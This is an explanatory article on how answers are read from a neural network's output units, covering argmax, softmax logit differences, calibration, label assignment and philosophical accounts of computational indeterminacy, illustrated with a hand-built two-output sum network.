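# How interpreters read an answer from a neural network's output units

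## What are output units, and how is an answer read from them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and transforms it in stages called layers. The last layer produces another list of numbers, each of which is the value of one output unit. An image classifier may have a thousand output units. A language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

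People get an answer from the output units' values by applying a rule, most often by choosing the name that goes with the largest value. Researchers who study how networks work use the same rule, because they need to know what a network answered before they can ask how it produced that answer.

### A network with two output units

Take a network with two inputs, the numbers a and b, and two output units, P and N. Its builder wants P to be the larger one when the sum of a and b is positive, and N to be the larger one when the sum is negative. Normally training would find a way to do this, but the task is easy enough to solve by hand:

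P = a + b

N = −(a + b)

When a = 3 and b = −5, unit P outputs −2 and unit N outputs 2. N's output is larger, so a reader takes the answer to be "negative", which is correct. When a = 4 and b = 1, P outputs 5 and N outputs −5, so the reader takes the answer to be "positive". When a = 2 and b = −2, both units output 0, and the rule gives no answer unless someone adds a way to handle ties.

Published toy networks look much like this one. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with three inputs and two outputs, each output always the negative of the other. An input is read as class 1 if that class's output is at least as large as the other, so (1, 1, 3), which gives 5 and −5, is read as class 1. A similar network in *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) learned from a million pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 to return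 −1 when their product is zero or more and 1 when it is negative. That network has one output instead of the sum network's two, so reading its answer requires a different rule.

### Units, weights and activations

According to Stanford University's *Units in Neural Networks*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and then usually passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. In the sum network, P has a weight of 1 on both a and b, and N has a weight of −1 on both. Both units have a bias of zero and no activation function.

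The resulting number is the unit's activation. 3Blue1Brown's introductory lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a neuron (another word for a unit) as "a thing that holds a number", which in that lesson always lies between 0 and 1. Many networks put no such limit on their last layer, and the raw value of an output unit there is called a logit. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Neural Networks* point out that logits can be negative, so the −2 on P is ordinary.

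Most networks also have layers between the input and the output. The sum network can have one too and still give the same answers. One unit in this layer, h₁, computes a + b but returns zero when the result is negative. Another, h₂, does the same with −(a + b). The outputs are then P = h₁ − h₂ and N = h₂ − h₁. For the inputs 3 and −5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so P is −2 and N is 2, as before. The two versions agree on every other input as well.

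The units h₁ and h₂ are hidden units. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains that "hidden" means only that a unit is neither an input nor an output. A layer's hidden state is the set of values of all its hidden units, here the pair (0, 2). A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, treated as a single signal. For example, h₁ − h₂ is a direction in this hidden layer, and it equals the sum. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that a researcher fits to hidden states to recover information, such as whether the sum is greater than 10.

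Researchers need such tools because hidden units have no names. According to *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), most existing approaches look for patterns of hidden activation that correlate with concepts people already have. Output units, by contrast, have names before training starts.

### How training ties an output to a class

To train the sum network instead of building it, one would collect many pairs of numbers and label each pair "positive" or "negative". Because the network works only with numbers, the person setting up the training converts each label into a pair of target values, one for each output unit. "Positive" becomes (1, 0), with the 1 in P's place, and "negative" becomes (0, 1). Targets with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else are called one-hot.

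The scheme works for any number of classes. In the digit recogniser of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the target for a picture of a 6 is a list of ten numbers, all zero except the seventh, because the first stands for the digit 0. Science on Stage's *alternative network two layers*, a teaching page with an interactive two-output network, notes that image recognition networks use up to 1,000 output units, one for each class. The task therefore determines the size of the last layer, while the designer chooses the number and width of the hidden layers.

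Training then needs a measure of how far the outputs are from the target, called the loss. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled class, after a formula called softmax has turned the logits into probabilities. The US Naval Academy's *NNs for Regression and Classification* gives an example with three output units, for dog, cat and bird, whose logits are 1.2, 1.7 and −0.5. The cat logit is the largest, but a person labelled the picture as a dog, so the target is (1, 0, 0). The probability on dog is 0.35, so the loss is about 1.

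The same calculation for the hand-built network, with −2 on P and 2 on N, gives a loss of about 0.02 if the label is "negative". If the label were "positive", the loss would be about 4, and training would adjust the weights strongly toward "positive".

The training program works out how the loss would change with each weight and bias, shifts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many examples. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* explains why training uses the loss instead of the number of right answers. Most small changes to the weights don't change any answer, so the number of right answers stays the same and doesn't show which way to shift them. Training therefore uses the values of the output units, and the rule that picks the largest value is applied only afterwards.

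A network's output can be easy to read even when its weights are hard to explain. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives an example in which a network takes three true-or-false inputs, x, y and z, and must return y if x is true and z if it is not. A hand-designed network with two hidden units does this with weights of 1, −1 and 10 and an error of about 0.7%. A network of the same shape, trained for 10,000 passes through the data, had an error of at most 1% but weights such as 2.47, −2.74 and 0.0000236. Other runs can give quite different weights, and according to the chapter, it is hard to explain why the learned network works even at this size. But every run used the same targets, so an output near 1 means "true" whatever the weights are.

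### Taking the largest output

A classifier's output is usually read with argmax, short for "the argument that gives the maximum", which returns the position of the largest value in a list, not the value itself. Applied to (−2, 2), it returns the second position, and a person who knows that the second unit, N, stands for "negative" can read the answer from that. In a digit recogniser, argmax is applied to ten units. One such network in *Feedforward Neural Networks*, with 784 pixel inputs and 512 hidden units, gives the right digit for 97.0% of images that were not in its training data.

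Argmax returns only the position of the highest output, so it gives the same result for (−2, 2), (−200, 200) and (1.9, 2). Xie (2024), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*, notes that most people take the highest unit and often ignore the exact values, although those values may carry information. In Xie's example, a network shown a photograph of a golden retriever gives its highest output to "golden retriever", but the units for several other breeds, such as Brittany spaniel and papillon, are also high. For a picture of a dog racing a go-kart, "go-kart" has the highest output, and "sunglasses" and "crash helmet" have noticeable values.

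There are other rules, and the right one depends on how the network was trained. Suppose a network has a single output between 0 and 1 and has to tell whether an image shows a 9. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* suggests reading 0.5 or higher as "9" and anything lower as "not a 9", and calls this a convention. The book also considers recognising all ten digits with four output units instead of ten, although the ten-unit design learned the task better. Each of the four units would stand for one binary digit, and a reader would round each value to 0 or 1 and read off the number, so a 6 would appear as 0, 1, 1, 0. Argmax would be useless on this network. For a 6, it would pick whichever of the two middle units was slightly higher, and neither unit represents a decimal digit on its own.

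Even when a network has exactly two output units, an interpreter may have to read each one separately. In one experiment in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), a network with two output units learned two different logical formulas over the same inputs, one for each unit. The experimenters generated 50,000 inputs so that all four combinations of results were equally likely: both formulas false, both true, only the first true, and only the second true. Picking the unit with the larger value would not show which formulas were true, because both or neither could be.

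### The numbers, the readout rule and the question

A report that a network answered "negative" depends on three things: the numbers the network computed, here −2 and 2; the readout rule, which a person or program uses to turn those numbers into one of the permitted answers; and the question people take the answer to address, here whether the sum of a and b is positive or negative.

The same two numbers can serve other rules and other questions:

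| What a person does with P = −2 and N = 2 | The question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the larger, with P for "positive" and N for "negative" | Is the sum positive or negative? | Negative |
| Takes the larger, with P for "up" and N for "down", where a and b are two changes to a bank balance | Did the balance go up or down? | Down |
| Reads each unit alone, with anything above zero as "yes" | Is the sum above zero? Is it below zero? | No; yes |
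| Reads the value of P as it stands | What is the sum? | −2 |

All four answers are correct, and the weights are the same in every row.

Practitioners make choices of this kind all the time, mostly without mentioning them. Google's *Neural networks*, part of an online course, shows a network with four output units and a picture of a pear as input. The units are captioned "Is apple?", "Is orange?", "Is pear?" and "Is grape?", and their values are 0.34, 0.18, 0.84 and 0.07. These add up to 1.43, so they cannot be shares of a single choice among the four fruits, which would add up to 1. Each value is a separate yes-or-no estimate, which a reader can know only from the captions and the way the network was set up.

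*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) formalizes the separation. It describes a model as a set of variables and the processes that connect them, and defines an interpretation as a mapping from some of those variables and processes to terms that people understand. The mapping names a variable, for instance "brightness", and gives its values a meaning, with 0 as dark and 1 as bright. The value 0.5 can't be read as a brightness or a size until somebody says which variable it belongs to. According to the paper, a neural network's inputs and outputs typically come with an interpretation, while its internal variables typically do not.

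Even a faithful interpretation may not be the only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit, a part of a network that carries out some task, as a simpler model whose output matches the circuit's to within a set error. The interpreter chooses the level of detail, and different levels give different interpretations of the same circuit. At one extreme, the circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, which is accurate but unhelpful.

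The network contains only the numbers, not the rule or the question. The software people run often includes the rest, as a line of code that finds the largest output and a list that pairs position 1 with "positive" and position 2 with "negative". That code runs after the network has finished, and a programmer can rewrite it without changing any weights. If someone swaps the two words in the list, the network still outputs −2 and 2 for the inputs 3 and −5, but the screen now shows "positive" instead of "negative".

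## Why are two output units compared instead of reading one alone?

In the hand-built sum network, the sign of P alone gives the answer, because P is above zero exactly when the sum is. This works only because the builder made N the negative of P. Training with softmax and cross-entropy does not require this relation, and a trained network can give correct answers with both logits below zero, both far above zero, or one of them constant.

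### Only the difference affects the probability

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. With zP and zN for the two logits, the probability on P is

p(P) = exp(zP) / (exp(zP) + exp(zN))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(zP) gives

p(P) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(zP − zN)))

The logits now appear only as the logit difference, zP − zN. Adding the same constant to both logits leaves the difference and therefore the probability unchanged. This is called the shift invariance of softmax.

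Suppose the logits are −1 on P and −3 on N. The difference is 2, so the probability on P is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, and the answer is "positive". Someone who looked only at P and took a value below zero to mean "no" would get the opposite answer. Logits of 99 on P and 97 on N also give 0.88, because the difference is still 2.

The function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid, which people normally use to turn a single output into a probability. Two outputs with softmax are therefore equivalent to one output with a sigmoid. *Preparation 5*, course notes from Calvin University, shows this by subtracting the second logit from both, which makes the second zero and the first equal to the difference between them. The notes add that the two designs may differ slightly in practice because of how training adjusts their weights.

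The same trick produces many versions of the sum network:

| Version of the network | P and N for inputs 4 and 1 | P and N for inputs 3 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| P = a + b, N = −(a + b) | 5 and −5 | −2 and 2 |
| The same, with 100 added to both | 105 and 95 | 98 and 102 |
| P = 2(a + b), N = 0 | 10 and 0 | −4 and 0 |
| P = 0, N = −2(a + b) | 0 and −10 | 0 and 4 |

The difference is 10 in every row of the middle column and −4 in every row of the last, so all four versions give the same answers with the same probabilities. In the bottom row, P always outputs 0, so it carries no information about the sum. The network still answers "positive" whenever it should, because N is below zero in those cases.

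### Training leaves the common level open

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. For softmax with cross-entropy, it equals the unit's probability minus its target. With logits of −1 on P and −3 on N and the label "positive", the gradient is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12 on P and 0.12 − 0 = 0.12 on N. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes P up and N down equally strongly.

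The two gradients always sum to zero because the probabilities add up to one and so do the targets. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine their common level.

Other things determine that level, such as the penalty on large weights that some training set-ups add. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* points out that such a penalty makes one solution the best among all those with the same predictions. In the sum network, the squares of the four weights add up to 4 when N mirrors P, but to 8 when N is held at zero, so a penalty on squared weights would favour the mirrored version. A reader could then rely on P alone, but only because of the penalty.

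In language models, each token has an output vector, a list of weights that the network combines with its last hidden state to get the token's logit. The average of these vectors also depends on how training adjusts the weights. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, proved that under plain gradient descent the changes to the vectors cancel out, so their average stays where it started. Most language models are instead trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. Rare tokens then take relatively larger steps, so the changes no longer cancel and the average drifts. In models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the average vector grew to 82% of the typical length of a single vector. With a modified Adam that scales all tokens alike, it was 3%.

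This drift has no effect on the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and the rest at 128. The highest logit has a probability of 0.142, which falls to 0.091 if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so a high common level can make training unstable. To prevent this, they subtract the average output vector from every token's vector, which centres the logits on zero without changing any probability.

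A more common remedy is an extra term in the loss called z-loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, sets this term to 0.0001 times the square of log Z, where Z is the total that softmax divides by. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, shows that adding the same number to every logit directly changes this term but leaves cross-entropy unchanged. If log Z were exactly zero, each logit would equal the logarithm of its own probability. The logits −1 and −3 would become −0.13 and −2.13, and a reader could recover the 0.88 from P alone. But the sign of P would still be useless, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

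A classifier can also be trained to give the common level a meaning of its own. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses it to represent how likely the input itself is, while the differences between logits still determine the class. An ordinary classifier is not trained this way, so its common level cannot be read as the likelihood of the input.

Rounding can also upset the balance between the two gradients. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) corrects a bug that Prieto and colleagues identified in 2025. Once the correct unit's lead is large enough, about 16.6 in the common 32-bit number format, standard code rounds its gradient to zero but keeps the gradients on the other units. In a two-output network, training would then go on lowering the incorrect unit without raising the correct one. In one arithmetic task, test accuracy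 fell from 61% to 23% when the network reached that point, but kept rising to 85% with the corrected code.

### When each unit has its own loss

The case for comparing units depends on the softmax loss. Some networks instead pass each output unit through its own sigmoid and compute a separate yes-or-no loss for it. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) compares the two approaches. Softmax cross-entropy requires the correct class's logit to be higher than the others for the same example, while the separate losses require that logit to be above zero and all the others to be below zero.

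With separate losses, the logits −1 and −3 are instead read one at a time. The sigmoid gives 0.27 for P and 0.05 for N, so the answers to "Is the sum positive?" and "Is the sum negative?" are both "no", which would be correct if the sum were zero. If the label were "positive", the gradients would be −0.73 on P and 0.05 on N. These do not cancel, so training would raise the common level until P was above zero.

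The bias terms show the same contrast. Li and colleagues prove that, without a penalty on the biases, the softmax loss has a line of equally good solutions, differing only by a constant added to every bias. The separate losses have just one solution. Li and colleagues also caution that the boundary between "yes" and "no" may not be exactly zero in practice.

An interpreter has to know the loss before choosing a readout rule. Softmax training teaches the network to get the comparison between units right, and the sign of a single unit has no fixed meaning. When each unit is trained with a separate loss, its sign indicates yes or no for that unit, as in Google's fruit example, where the four values added up to 1.43. Taking the largest value can still make sense there if the picture is known to show exactly one fruit, but it ignores the possibility that every answer is "no".

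### A network that detects only negative results

Even when comparing the two units is the right rule, it can mislead readers about what each unit does. The forum post *2 digit subtraction* follows up a study of how one language model chooses a sign. The model is a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the type of network behind current language models. Given "46 − 16 =", it must output "+" and then "30". If the second number is larger, it must output "−" first.

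The "+" and "−" logits vary with the size of the result only when the result is negative. When the first number, a, is larger than the second, b, the "+" logit stays at around 20 and the "−" logit at around 0. When b is larger, the "+" logit falls and the "−" logit rises by about the same amount, both in proportion to b − a.

To see how the model answers without evidence, the researcher set the internal representations of the number inputs to zero. The "+" logit was then 18.6 and the "−" logit was 6.21, so the model always answered "+". That was correct for 50.5% of problems, the share of all pairs from 0 to 99 in which a is at least as large as b. So "+" is the default, and the network detects only negative results.

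In 270 of the hidden layer's 512 neurons, the value before the activation function changes steadily with a − b. The activation function replaces negative values with zero, which removes the trend when a is larger and keeps it when b is larger. Across all the neurons, the output weights for "+" and those for "−" form two vectors about 149 degrees (0.83π) apart, where 180 would make them exact opposites, so a neuron that raises the "−" logit tends to lower the "+" logit.

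The researcher tested this account by ablation, which means switching off parts of a network to see what changes. Setting the 270 neurons to zero cut the accuracy of the sign from 98.5% to 12.7%, while zeroing the other 242 left it practically unchanged. The default alone would achieve 50.5%, so the 270 neurons probably also help to maintain the default. In a gentler test, the researcher replaced every neuron's value before the activation function with a linear function of a − b, and accuracy was still 97.93%.

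Comparing "+" with "−" gives the right answer for nearly every problem, but it is wrong to read "+" as a detector of positive results, because its logit is about as high when there are no numbers as when the result is 90. This conclusion doesn't depend on the arbitrary level shared by all the logits, because the difference between the two logits also stays roughly flat when a is larger than b and changes only as b grows larger than a.

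The evidence comes from a single network, and another training run might produce a different default. The sequel also reports a bug in the first study's calculation of how attention, an earlier stage of the model, contributes to the neurons' input. The resting logits and the ablation results do not use that calculation.

### Ties and unequal costs

When a equals b, the result is neither positive nor negative. The researcher wrote 50 − 50 as "+0" in the training data, so zero counts as positive. The model learned this convention, so its two logits need not be equal for such a problem. The hand-built sum network has no such convention, so a sum of 0 gives both outputs a probability of 0.5. Many programs return the first of the tied positions, so the answer then depends on the order in which the programmer listed the units.

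Exact ties are surprisingly common in large models because many of them run on 16-bit numbers, which have so few digits of precision that two slightly different logits can round to the same value. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore computes the final logits in a 32-bit format before measuring the gap between the top two. Near-ties can also change a model's answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models that always chose the most probable token, varying only the type and number of processors and how many requests they handled at once. The same question could still get different answers, because rounding swapped the top two tokens and the text then diverged.

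A reader may also have good reason not to choose the larger output. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) recommends choosing the class with the lowest expected cost when one kind of error is worse than the other. In a loan example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, rating a bad borrower as good has a cost of 5, and rating a good borrower as bad has a cost of 1.

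Let p be the probability that the borrower is bad. Answering "good" has an expected cost of 5p, and answering "bad" has an expected cost of 1 − p. "Bad" therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/6. The documentation gives the threshold as 1/5, which is correct for the odds, p / (1 − p), but not for the probability.

The same threshold works on logits. The logarithm of 1/5 is −1.61, so the reader should answer "bad" whenever the "bad" logit is no more than 1.61 below the "good" logit. If the logits are 0 for "bad" and 1 for "good", taking the larger gives "good", but the probability of "bad" is 0.27, which is high enough to make "bad" the better answer given the costs. Moving the threshold this way has the same effect as adding 1.61 to the "bad" logit and then taking the larger. This can change the answer, unlike adding 1.61 to both logits.

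### When the difference measures confidence

The loan calculation assumes that 27 in 100 borrowers given a probability of 0.27 turn out to be bad. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) defines a two-way classifier as calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the inputs that receive it belong to the class. A calibrated network need not be accurate. If half of all sums are positive, a network that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish positive sums from the rest.

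The sum network has the opposite problem. It classifies every input correctly except ties, which it leaves undecided. But when the sum is 0.1, its logit difference is 0.2, which gives a probability of only 0.55 that the sum is positive, even though every input with that probability has a positive sum. The logit difference measures the size of the sum, which need not match how often the network is right.

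The probability also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the weights and biases in a network's last layer would double every logit difference. A difference of 2 would become 4, and the probability would rise from 0.88 to 0.98, but every answer would stay the same. Checking only which output is larger would not reveal this rise, so confidence has to be tested separately.

The usual test sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. According to work cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), binning tends to make this figure too low.

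*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks of the time were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones. Its simplest remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number chosen on held-out examples. With a temperature of 2, a difference of 2 between two logits becomes 1, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but the answer stays the same. Platt scaling, a related method for two classes, also adds an offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which that offset is zero. A nonzero offset can change answers because it shifts the point at which the probability crosses 0.5.

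These corrections can work very well. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut the calibration error of cell-image classifiers by 85 to 95 percent in an earlier study by the same team. But a correction fitted on one sort of data may not work on another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data became less like the training data.

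Calibration in language models depends heavily on the stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models trained only to predict text usually have well-calibrated token probabilities, and that the later training that turns them into assistants damages this calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the change on 22,267 factual questions and found that the calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B, an open-weight model, rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Calibration also depends on how the model answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), models without the later training were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first.

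A badly calibrated difference can still help a reader decide which answers to check. According to the Pap smear paper, if a network overstates all its probabilities by the same factor, its most confident answers may still be its most reliable. A doctor could then send the cases with the smallest differences to a colleague without trusting the percentages.

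## What makes one output unit mean "positive" and the other "negative"?

Comparing two logits shows which output unit is higher, but not which word that unit stands for. In the hand-built sum network, P stands for "positive" because the builder chose that meaning. The builder could have set P = −(a + b) and N = a + b, and the network would have worked just as well with P standing for "negative" and N for "positive".

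### Swapping the labels before and after training

Training also leaves the programmer to choose which output unit means "positive". Suppose one programmer trains a sum network with (1, 0) as the target for "positive" and (0, 1) as the target for "negative". A second programmer swaps the two targets and the starting weights of the two output units. Softmax and cross-entropy treat all output units alike, so both networks have the same loss at every step, and their weights change by the same amounts, with the two output units swapped. If the first network ends with logits of −2 and 2 for the inputs 3 and −5, the second ends with 2 and −2.

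Training programs normally draw the starting weights at random, in the same way for every output unit, so either of two units can learn to mean "positive" as easily as the other. A digit recogniser with ten output units has 3,628,800 possible pairings of digits with units, all equally easy to learn.

Swapping the words in the label list after training, as in the earlier example, also reverses every answer. The two swaps cancel out:

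| Target for "positive" in training | Label list | Logits of P and N for 3 and −5 | Answer on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | P "positive", N "negative" | −2 and 2 | Negative |
| (1, 0) | P "negative", N "positive" | −2 and 2 | Positive (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | P "positive", N "negative" | 2 and −2 | Positive (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | P "negative", N "positive" | 2 and −2 | Negative |

The screen shows the right answer whenever the list agrees with the targets.

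Suppose one trainer deliberately uses (0, 1) for "positive". Another means to use (1, 0) but has mistakenly labelled every pair with a negative sum "positive" and every pair with a positive sum "negative". Both send the same numbers to the program, so both can get exactly the same network. The first trainer would call it perfect, but the second, reading (1, 0) as "positive", would find it wrong about every sum.

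### One gate, two logical functions

Engineers have long known of this problem in simpler devices. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) credits the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with an example from about 1950 that is essentially the same as the paper's own. The paper's example is a gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output, in which every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high.

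| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | False, false: false | True, true: true |
| Low | High | Low | False, true: false | True, false: true |
| High | Low | Low | True, false: false | False, true: true |
| High | High | High | True, true: true | False, false: false |

If high means "true", the gate computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. If low means "true", the same gate computes OR, which is true when at least one input is.

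Fresco and colleagues call the list of voltages the gate's grounding function, and the assignment of words or digits to those voltages a labelling. The grounding function is a hypothesis about the device that a voltmeter can refute, but the labelling is a free choice. When two labellings with the same words give different logical functions, Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the device computes.

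Some gates, however, stay the same when "true" and "false" are swapped throughout. A NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one, is still a NOT gate after the swap. Logicians call this property self-duality. A majority vote among three inputs also has it. Self-dual functions become rare as the number of inputs grows. Of the 2^(2^n) functions with n inputs, 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual. That makes 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs, but only 1 in 65,536 of those with five.

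If a gate is self-dual, we can tell which function it computes without knowing which voltage means "true", but its polarity is harder to recover. Learning that a gate computes NOT doesn't reveal which voltage is which, whereas learning that the gate in the table is supposed to compute AND is enough to work out that high must mean "true".

### Flipping the sum network

Like the NOT gate, the sum network can be read in more than one way. On the usual reading, a numeral fed into it stands for the number it names, and a higher P means "positive". On another reading, each numeral x stands for −x and the output labels are swapped, so a higher P means "negative".

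P is higher exactly when a + b is above zero. On the new reading, the numerals a and b stand for the numbers −a and −b, whose sum is −(a + b). When P is higher, this sum is below zero, so "negative" is correct. When N is higher, the sum is above zero, so "positive" is correct. For example, the numerals 3 and −5 make N higher, and they now stand for −3 and 5, which add up to 2. A sum of zero is still a tie.

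Both readings fit every possible pair, including untried ones, so further testing cannot show which is right. In the version with hidden units, examining those units doesn't help either. On the original reading, h₁ holds the sum whenever the sum is positive. On the flipped reading, it holds the size of the sum whenever the sum is negative, and the rest of the calculation can be reinterpreted in the same way. A person can choose between the readings by stipulating that "3" means three, but then that decision about the inputs determines what the outputs mean.

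AND behaves differently because it has a bias. If 1 stands for high and −1 for low, the gate's output is high when a + b − 1 is above zero. Reversing the signs of the inputs and the output gives a + b + 1 above zero, which is OR. The sum network has a bias of zero, so the flip doesn't change what it computes. A network that tests whether a sum is above 10 would, after the flip, correctly test whether a sum is above −10. Anyone who knew which of these two tests its maker intended could deduce the polarity.

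Trained networks may contain small clues of this sort. The subtraction model described earlier learned to write 50 − 50 as "+0". If we swapped the meanings of the two units, zero would count as negative, so someone who knew that the training data treated zero as positive could tell the two readings apart. But they couldn't learn that from the weights alone.

### Grouping values and interpreting them

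In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish the choice of labels from the earlier choice of which values count as the same signal. Their example is a device with three voltage levels: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise.

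A person who groups low and middle together as "false" and treats high as "true" gets XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. A person who groups middle and high together as "true" gets OR. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy. Swapping "true" and "false" can't turn XOR into OR, because the groups differ. With the second grouping, though, swapping the two words turns OR into AND. They call this interpretative indeterminacy.

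In a classifier, the readout rule sorts outputs into groups, and the label list gives each group its meaning. The rule "take the larger" puts all outputs with P above N into one group, whatever their values. A rule that returned "undecided" whenever the logits were less than 1 apart would group the same outputs differently. Agreeing on a rule doesn't settle which group means "positive", because that depends on the label list.

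In ordinary arithmetic, what a device computes also depends on how its numerals are interpreted. A device that takes in 2 and 3 and returns 5 is an adder if each numeral stands for its usual number. If each numeral x stands for 2 to the power of x, the inputs are 4 and 8, the output is 32, and the device multiplies. Similarly, a slide rule user adds two lengths and reads off a product because the scale is logarithmic.

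Philosophers disagree about what settles such cases. Most write about brains and minds, but their answers also apply to output units and lead to different advice for someone who finds a network without its label list.

### Meaning from the maker's decision

Most users of a classifier would probably say that P means "positive" because the person who made the network says so. Fresco and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett defending a similar view of artefacts, that what counts as an input to a machine and what counts as interference depends on the designer's choice. Dennett adds that brains have no designer to interview and no blueprint.

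The view explains how a network can be wrong. Feser (2010), explaining the philosopher Fred Dretske's ideas, gives the example of a doorbell. When a fault makes the bell ring, people still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because they gave the bell that function. Similarly, if P is higher for 3 and −5, the network has made a mistake, because somebody assigned P to "positive" and the sum is negative. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, denies that computers process numerical information in the true sense, because symbols are information only if they matter to whatever manipulates them. The numbers in the sum network matter only to its users.

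The best objection comes from Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of *Meaning and mental representation* (1989). Intending something to represent is different from succeeding. A programmer may name a piece of data "K-clubs" and intend it to represent the king of clubs in a game of bridge, but Cummins argues that if the program fails badly enough, the data doesn't represent that card. The careless trainer is in a similar position. On the maker's-decision view, the network is wrong about every sum, although swapping two words would make it a perfect classifier.

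A defender can accept this. A thermometer with its scale printed upside down gives wrong temperatures, not right ones in an unusual notation. The maker's decision sets a standard, and a device that fails to meet it is faulty.

That answer is harder to apply when several people make decisions. Suppose the trainer assigns P to "positive", and a later programmer ships the same weights with the labels swapped but reverses the sign of each numeral before feeding it to the network. Both products work. Anyone who holds this view must then either specify whose decision counts or accept that P means different things in the two products.

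If the maker's decision fixes what the output units mean, the units of a network found without its list still have meanings, because the maker did decide. The finder can look for those meanings in the training files or the maker's notes, or ask the maker. Tests provide only indirect evidence. If P is higher for positive sums, the maker probably assigned it to "positive", because makers usually get what they want from training. If the files and notes are gone and the maker is dead, the finder may have no way to be certain.

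### Meaning from history and use

Other philosophers look for functions that don't depend on anyone's decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their theories hold that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Most proponents take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood.

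Dretske's example is a marine bacterium with a built-in magnet. In the northern hemisphere, the magnet guides it north and downward, away from surface water with too much oxygen. If someone moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, the same magnet guides it upward into water that can kill it. On Dretske's account, the magnet then misrepresents where the safe water is, because its natural function is to guide the bacterium there. The magnet has its polarity because bacteria with the opposite polarity did badly in the north, not because a designer chose it.

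Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) presents a theory from the same family, in which a signal's meaning depends mainly on whatever uses the signal. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey makes the call, and the behaviour of the monkeys that respond determines what it means. The call means that their response would help them survive in the current circumstances.

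Suppose the sum network is part of a water tank's controller. Sensors on two pipes report each flow in litres, positive for water coming in and negative for water going out. A pump adds water whenever N is higher. On a view like Millikan's, a higher N means that the tank is losing water, because that is the condition in which the pump's response keeps the tank full, and people have left the controller in place because it does this. Training can also provide a history. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that Dretske explains some functions by learning, and training keeps the weight changes that make P high for the examples with P's label.

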